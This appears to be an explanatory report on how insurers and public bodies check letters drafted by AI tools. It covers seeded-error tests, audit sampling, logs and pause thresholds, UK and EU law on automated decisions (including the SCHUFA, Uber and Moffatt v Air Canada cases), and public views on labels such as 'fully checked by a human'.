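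A second approver helps most by finding errors that the first handler could not see. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten psychology papers with a total of 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The study did not count false alarms, which would also have accumulated. People in the same office may miss more of the same errors than different AI systems do, so a second person may add less.

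A second approver can be worth the cost for refusals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and the first handler catches 35 of them, leaving 15 wrong letters, or 1.5 per cent. If a wrong refusal costs £600 and a second approver working from the customer's message catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors, the check saves an average of £6.30 a letter, more than its £3 cost. If the second approver reads only the draft and catches 10 per cent, the check saves 90p a letter, which would not cover even a £1 check.

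Requiring two reviewers to sign off can also weaken the check if each relies on the other to catch mistakes. To prevent this, the software can show the second reviewer the customer's message without the first reviewer's decision, then compare the two decisions.

A delay before sending gives people and software a chance to stop a message when they discover a problem. At a little under 500 messages a day, a two-hour hold would keep about 120 in the queue. If a handler noticed that the tool was quoting last year's excess, the insurer could withdraw every affected message still in the queue. The hold takes no staff time, but customers wait longer, and it is useless if nobody looks at the messages again. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is not evidence for this kind of delay, because it came before people saw the suggestion.

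### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An insurer can measure the catch rate directly by seeding errors, because it knows how many it planted. The software alters a draft or a field, places it in the normal queue and blocks it from being sent. Once the handler has approved or corrected it, the software reveals the change and returns the original item for a proper check. Managers should tell staff that errors are seeded, but not which items contain them.

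If handlers find 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so the true rate could be only a little over half. Finding 140 of 200 would give the same estimate but narrow the interval to about 63 to 76 per cent. Results for individual handlers are far less certain. For a handler who finds three of five, the interval is about 23 to 88 per cent, which is too wide to justify discipline or praise.

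The estimate also depends on which errors the insurer plants. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors, and handlers find 27 of the 30 wrong figures and eight of the 20 missing conditions. The result is still 70 per cent. But if three-quarters of the tool's real errors are missing conditions, handlers working at the same rates would catch only about 53 per cent of all its errors.

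The mix of seeded errors should match the mix the insurer finds in its audits and corrections. If a seeded draft includes another customer's details, they should be invented so that the test cannot leak real data. Seeded errors should be few compared with the tool's own errors, because handlers check more carefully when errors are common.

### Auditing mail that has gone out

A random audit estimates how many errors get past review. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen messages can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of messages checked. At 10,000 messages a month, an audit that finds no errors is still consistent with up to about 100 missed errors a month.

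That limit assumes the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises to about 1.25 per cent. To find errors like the dishwasher date, the audit has to start from the customer's message.

A sample of all messages gives little information about uncommon types. If a tenth of the messages are refusals, a sample of 300 will contain about 30, and finding no errors in those 30 rules out only an error rate above about 10 per cent. The insurer should sample refusals separately.

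Audits can also test the catch rate estimated from seeded errors. Suppose handlers correct 280 real errors in a month and an audit of 300 sent messages finds four that they missed. This suggests that handlers missed about 133 errors across all 10,000 messages, so they caught 280 of 413, or 68 per cent. That is close to the 70 per cent estimated from seeding, but with only four audited errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 45 to 89 per cent. If the two estimates stayed far apart over several months, the insurer would have reason to think its seeded errors were easier or harder to find than real ones.

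### Why complaints and approval rates mislead

Customers can complain only about errors they recognise. A policyholder can spot the wrong date for her kitchen flood, but another customer may never learn that a draft left out part of the cover, and few people report an overpayment. Suppose 80 errors get past review. If customers recognise 20 of them and complain about half of those, the insurer will receive ten complaints. It should investigate all ten, but it cannot use them to identify the other 70 errors.

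Approval rates have the same weakness as edit rates, because the same figure can come from a good tool or from poor checking. Suppose one team's tool gets 1 per cent of drafts wrong and the team catches every error. Another team's tool gets 4 per cent wrong and the team catches a quarter of the errors. If neither team rejects correct drafts, both approve 99 per cent. But the second team sends 300 incorrect messages for every 10,000 drafts, while the first sends none.

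### What to log, and when to stop

Good reviewers can hide how bad a tool is, because once they fix a mistake, the finished file usually looks the same as if the tool had been right. Karl Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, makes this point in an opinion piece, *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. He wants organisations to keep the unedited draft, record important corrections as near misses, and measure how often staff have to restore context or rewrite conclusions.

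For the insurer, a useful log would contain these records:

| Record | What the insurer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original message and attachments, or a reference to them | What the customer actually wrote |
| Extracted fields and unedited draft, with the versions of the model and approved wording | Which errors came from the tool |
| Each edit, with a reason | How many edits corrected errors and how many changed the style |
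| Version sent, with its recipient | What the customer received |
| Time spent, and which sources the handler opened | Whether handlers are approving drafts without looking |
| Handler and any second approver | Who can explain the decision |

Reviewers can record the reason for an edit quickly. With the tool in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), reviewers verify, modify or reject each extracted value, and the tool labels modified values "Revised" for later analysis. The insurer could add buttons for a wrong fact, a missing fact, a wrong recipient and a change of wording. It should still delete full prompts and drafts on schedule, because the log itself can leak.

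The insurer should decide in advance how many errors in messages that skip review will make it return that type of message to full review. For example, it could set the threshold at five or more errors in a sample of 300 unread acknowledgements. If it is right to believe that only 0.5 per cent are wrong, a sample would reach that threshold only about 2 per cent of the time.

If handlers are missing errors in the messages they review, the insurer should pause AI drafting for that type of message and have staff write the replies until it has repaired the check. Adding more review would make the problem worse, because a longer queue leaves handlers less time for each message. A reasonable trigger for the pause would be handlers finding fewer than 30 of 50 seeded errors, since with a true catch rate of 70 per cent this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time.

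A single case is enough to justify a pause for some events, such as a letter containing another customer's medical details or a payment to an account the customer did not choose. Full review should also resume when a new model, form or product is introduced, and continue until fresh audits are available.

### Three messages, three checks

Suppose the insurer's monthly mail includes 200 requests to change bank details, 6,000 messages that need only an acknowledgement and 1,000 claims that the tool proposes to refuse.

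Suppose an insurer receives an email in a policyholder's name asking it to pay her £640 into a new bank account. Even if a fraudster wrote the email, the tool may extract the account number correctly and draft a polite confirmation, so comparing the draft with the email cannot reveal the fraud. The handler should call the policyholder on the number already in her file, not one given in the email, and ask her to read out the account number. The handler types it in without seeing the tool's version, and a second person approves the change. The insurer then notifies the policyholder at her old contact details and holds payments to the new account for two days, which gives the real customer time to object.

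The software writes acknowledgements by filling in a fixed template with the customer's name and a reference number, and it takes the address from the verified record. It leaves out details of the claim, so a misdirected message discloses little. Rules route complaints and reports of a death to a person. The other acknowledgements are sent without human review, and an auditor checks 300 a month.

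**The refusal.** Before seeing any draft, the handler reads the policyholder's message, enters 3 March as the date of loss and chooses to pay rather than refuse or ask for more information. The software finds that the tool extracted 12 January, blocks the tool's draft refusal and links to the sentence about the dishwasher. A colleague confirms 3 March from the message, and the tool writes a new draft. If the handler had also chosen to refuse, a second approver would still have had to decide from the message before the refusal was sent.

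| | Bank details | Acknowledgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Fraud | Wrong recipient | Rejecting a valid claim |
| Most important check | Call to the number on file | Fixed template and address rule | Decision from the message before seeing the draft |
| Second person | Every change | None | Every refusal |
| Delay | Two days before payment | None | Two hours before sending |
| Staff time | 6 minutes each | 1 minute for each of 300 audited | 7 minutes each |
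| Total a month | 20 hours | 5 hours | 117 hours |

These checks take about 142 hours a month, plus 17 hours for asking handlers to decide first on 1,000 payments. Reading each of the 7,200 drafts for one minute would take 120 hours, mostly on acknowledgements. The refusal can still be wrong if the handler misreads the message and also types 12 January, because the software will then find no mismatch. Only the second approver could then stop the letter, so they should not see the date until they have read the message.

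## What do the law and regulators require of the person who checks?

The law does not require an insurer to have a person read every letter that an AI tool drafts. Data protection rules on automated decisions apply only to important decisions about a person, and only when no employee has a real part in the decision. A handler who approves refusals without reading the customers' messages may not count as having a real part.

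### When does a reply become a decision?

According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement. ICO calls this automated decision-making (ADM).

Most of the invented insurer's drafts do not meet the first condition because they contain no decision. The ICO treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A letter that thanks the policyholder for her message and asks for the plumber's invoice contains no conclusion about her.

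The ICO lists the denial of insurance among the outcomes that may be significant. Losing £640 could cause serious hardship for some customers but only inconvenience others. If an organisation cannot confidently tell these groups apart, the ICO advises it to apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

It is harder to say whether the tool has decided anything. ICO does not count software as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as accepting the payment cards a business has chosen to take. The insurer's rule against paying for losses before cover began looks just as simple, and if the policyholder had typed 3 March into a "date of loss" box, the software would only have had to compare two dates. But the tool had to work out the date of the flood from her message, and it chose the day a dishwasher was installed. The refusal depends on that analysis of her personal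 information, so a regulator could reasonably call the result a decision, although ICO gives no example involving data extracted from a letter.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

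In the leading case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division between scoring and deciding. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would have left a gap, because the agency could have denied making a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.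 The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

The ruling weakens the defence that software only makes recommendations. If handlers almost always follow the tool's proposed refusals, a customer in the EU could argue that the proposal is the decision. Accurate proposals might not protect the insurer, because the Court's reasoning depended on how much weight banks gave the score, not on its accuracy.

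The insurer could still challenge the customer's argument. SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, which the GDPR calls profiling, whereas the insurer's tool extracts a date. The SCHUFA case also involved two separate companies, one of which held information the other lacked, while the insurer runs the tool itself and can explain the refusal.

A much larger case is now under appeal. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority holds that a human review must be effective and able to change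 the outcome. Losing an income is more serious than losing a £640 claim, but a handler's approval raises the same question of whether the human involvement is meaningful.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

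Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling. A refusal based on a fraud score therefore needs a closer look than one based on a date, because a handler can check the date in the customer's message but may be unable to explain or challenge the score.

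The Act does not define "meaningful", and ICO has not finished its guidance on the term. It issued the current draft for consultation on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so organisations are probably still working from the draft. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

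In the draft, the ICO expects a person to review every decision before the organisation applies it. The person needs the authority to change the outcome, the relevant data, and training in how the system works and where it fails. The ICO also expects a record of how the person was involved in each decision.

These expectations affect several of the controls that an insurer might use:

| Control on refusals | Does it count as meaningful involvement under the draft? |
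|---|---|
| A handler reads the message and decides before sending | Yes, if the handler can change the outcome |
| A handler reviews only refusals below a confidence threshold | Not for the refusals that skip review |
| An auditor samples refusals after sending | No, because the decision has already taken effect |
| A handler retypes the date and software decides | No, because the handler only supplies data |
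| A customer can ask for a human review afterwards | No, but this can be one of the safeguards for an automated decision |

Retyping the date of loss, as in the fourth row, is a good way to catch the dishwasher error and makes the decision more accurate. But the decision is still automated unless the handler also decides whether to pay, refuse or ask for more information.

A British insurer may choose to automate its refusals. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* tells employers that they can either involve a person consistently or make solely automated decisions with safeguards, and the same legal provisions apply to insurers. Under those safeguards, an insurer must tell customers about the automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. To automate a refusal that relies on health data, the insurer would also need either the customer's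 explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest condition. A travel insurer that refuses claims over medical history would therefore find automation harder to justify than a home insurer that refuses claims for burst pipes.

### Sixty refusals an hour

Suppose a handler approves 60 of the tool's proposed refusals an hour, or one a minute. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance sets a minimum time, so the pace alone does not determine whether the review is adequate, but it does limit how much the handler can have read. At 200 words a minute, a 150-word message takes 45 seconds and a 200-word draft takes a minute. A handler who read both could approve only about 34 refusals an hour, even without taking time to open the policy or think about the answer.

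The handler may well meet some of the ICO's expectations. They approve the draft before it is sent, the software has a reject button, and they may have had excellent training. The expectation that the handler will take the relevant data into account is harder to meet, because the customer's message is the only source for the date of loss, and at this pace the handler cannot be reading both the message and the draft in full. The handler's authority to reject drafts is also doubtful if rejections count against them.

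The log could show whether the handler is assessing the proposed refusals. If 5 per cent of them are wrong, a handler who reviews 420 in a seven-hour day will see about 21 wrong ones. A record of 420 approvals, no changes and no opened messages would be strong evidence that the handler was not assessing anything. Regulators have looked for this pattern for some time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. A high approval rate alone does not make decisions solely automated, but careful handlers would need the log to prove that they had looked.

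If the approvals do not count, the refusals are automated decisions. In the UK they may still be lawful, but the insurer has probably left out the safeguards because it believed a person was deciding. In the EU, the insurer would have to show that the refusals fall under one of Article 22's exceptions, perhaps by arguing that automation is necessary to perform the insurance contract. That argument would be hard to make if its own staff had decided such claims for years.

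Other organisations may have the same problem. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the ICO's November report on advertising also warns that a decision with some human involvement may still fall under the rules.

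A check can pass the legal test and still work badly. A handler with five minutes, full authority and the original message could meet the ICO's criteria and still miss half the wrong dates, because the criteria cover the handler's role and not the share of errors caught. Green similarly criticises oversight rules for assuming that people can do what the rules require.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires human oversight, but only of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

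Most correspondence tools fall outside these duties because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include answering customers' letters or handling claims for water damage in the home. The list does include assessing eligibility for public benefits, judging creditworthiness, and setting prices or assessing risk for life and health insurance. A benefits office would need to be more careful, because a tool that extracts an applicant's income and proposes a refusal could be evaluating eligibility, even if its supplier markets it as a drafting aid.

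Organisations with high-risk systems also have more time than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 50 of the Act sets disclosure duties, and human review affects only one of them. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This duty would not apply to a private letter about a claim, even if nobody had reviewed it, because the letter is not published to inform the public.

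Article 50 also requires suppliers to ensure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This clearly covers a chatbot, but probably not a letter that a handler has approved and sent. Suppliers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can detect it, with no exemption for text a person has reviewed. The insurer therefore probably has no duty under Article 50 to tell the policyholder that AI drafted her letter.

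### Who answers for a wrong statement?

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the rule was the opposite, and the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the reduction. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

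In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

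Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which required him to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

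An employee who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page before sending it could have prevented the dispute. But if an employee had to approve every answer, the chat would no longer have been instant. Involving a person also helps only if that person checks the relevant point. Moffatt phoned Air Canada the same day and learned roughly what the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that the representative discussed applying for it after travel.

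Air Canada would still have been responsible for the false answer if an employee had approved it, because it would still have been the airline's statement and Moffatt would have had just as much reason to rely on it. Evidence of careful checking might have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care, but a quick approval of an answer that contradicted its own policy page would probably have weakened that argument.

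The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a generative model. But the tribunal's reasoning about responsibility did not depend on the technology. An insurer that wrongly promises the policyholder all of her £640 should expect to be held responsible for the promise, whether a person or software wrote it. If the insurer wrongly refused her claim, the dispute would usually be about the insurance contract, and the handler's approval of the refusal would not make a valid claim invalid.

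### What a transparency record lets an outsider verify

British government departments also publish statements about their checks. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), central departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or interacts directly with the public. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for these departments. Other public bodies may publish records voluntarily, and the standard does not cover private insurers.

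Whether an extraction tool needs a record depends on its use. In the guidance's example, software that turns handwriting into text would probably not need a record if a department used it for an archive, but might if the department used it on application forms, because misread handwriting could affect who succeeds. The position is less clear for a drafting tool, because staff review its messages before they reach the public. A department could argue that this review leaves the tool with no significant influence. If that argument were accepted, even a weak check would keep the tool off the public register.

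The records contain a short description for general readers and a more detailed part for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. The detailed part names any outside supplier and gives the role of the senior person accountable for the tool. Once they have the information, most teams need three to five hours to write a record, which is enough time to describe a check but not to test it. Departments can withhold details, for example to protect security or a supplier's intellectual property.

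A record shows outsiders that a tool exists, who is accountable for it and where the department says a person steps in. They can then compare that account with later events. If a department has stated that staff check every address and a letter goes to the wrong person, a complainant can ask why the check didn't prevent this.

Outsiders cannot verify from the correspondence tools' records that the checks work. The Foreign Office's precision and recall figures, for example, measure its models' output before anyone reviews it. Outsiders would also need the results of audits or of tests with deliberately planted errors, the time staff spend on each item, and how often they open the source. They could request this information under freedom of information law, but a department that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch will have no such figure to release.

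### "Fully checked by a human"

The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) examined how people feel about receiving replies drafted by AI. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy held three-hour workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow in summer 2023. It also interviewed ten people who had written to government or answered a consultation, and nine representatives of transport organisations.

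Participants were more comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses than with AI drafting letters. They worried that it would reply coldly to people with emotional or personal problems, and many remembered customer service chatbots that had misunderstood them. Faster replies appealed to them only if the quality was good. Many suggested leaving complex or sensitive cases to staff.

Human checking did much to reassure them. They expected a reviewer to correct mistakes, add some warmth and be accountable if something went wrong. But some doubted that civil servants would check properly once they were used to the tool, and a smaller number feared that staff would lose the experience needed to review its work. A minority replied that poor checking probably happened already.

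The researchers tested three labels for the letters. Participants liked "Crafted using AI technology" least, because it did not mention a person and could suggest that nobody had read the original message. They liked "Developed using AI and reviewed by humans" better but found it cold. The clear favourite was a statement that AI had helped to draft the reply for efficiency, followed by "It has been fully checked by a human." Some participants thought a label was unnecessary or might make people distrust a correct answer.

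The researchers interpreted this as support for the highest degree of transparency. But the favourite label was also the most reassuring of the three, so it is unclear whether participants wanted openness or comfort. The groups were small, and many participants had never used ChatGPT at the time. The findings are useful for identifying people's concerns, but not for estimating what share of the public would accept AI-drafted letters today.

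"Fully checked" is also a factual claim. It would be untrue of a letter approved after a glance at the draft, and very hard to defend at 60 refusals an hour. Even if reviewers caught 70 per cent of errors, 120 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly messages would carry the label and contain an error from the old tool. An organisation could instead state what its staff did, for example that an employee read the customer's message and compared the reply with it. The researchers did not test that wording, and it may reassure people less, but the organisation could confirm from its log that it was true.
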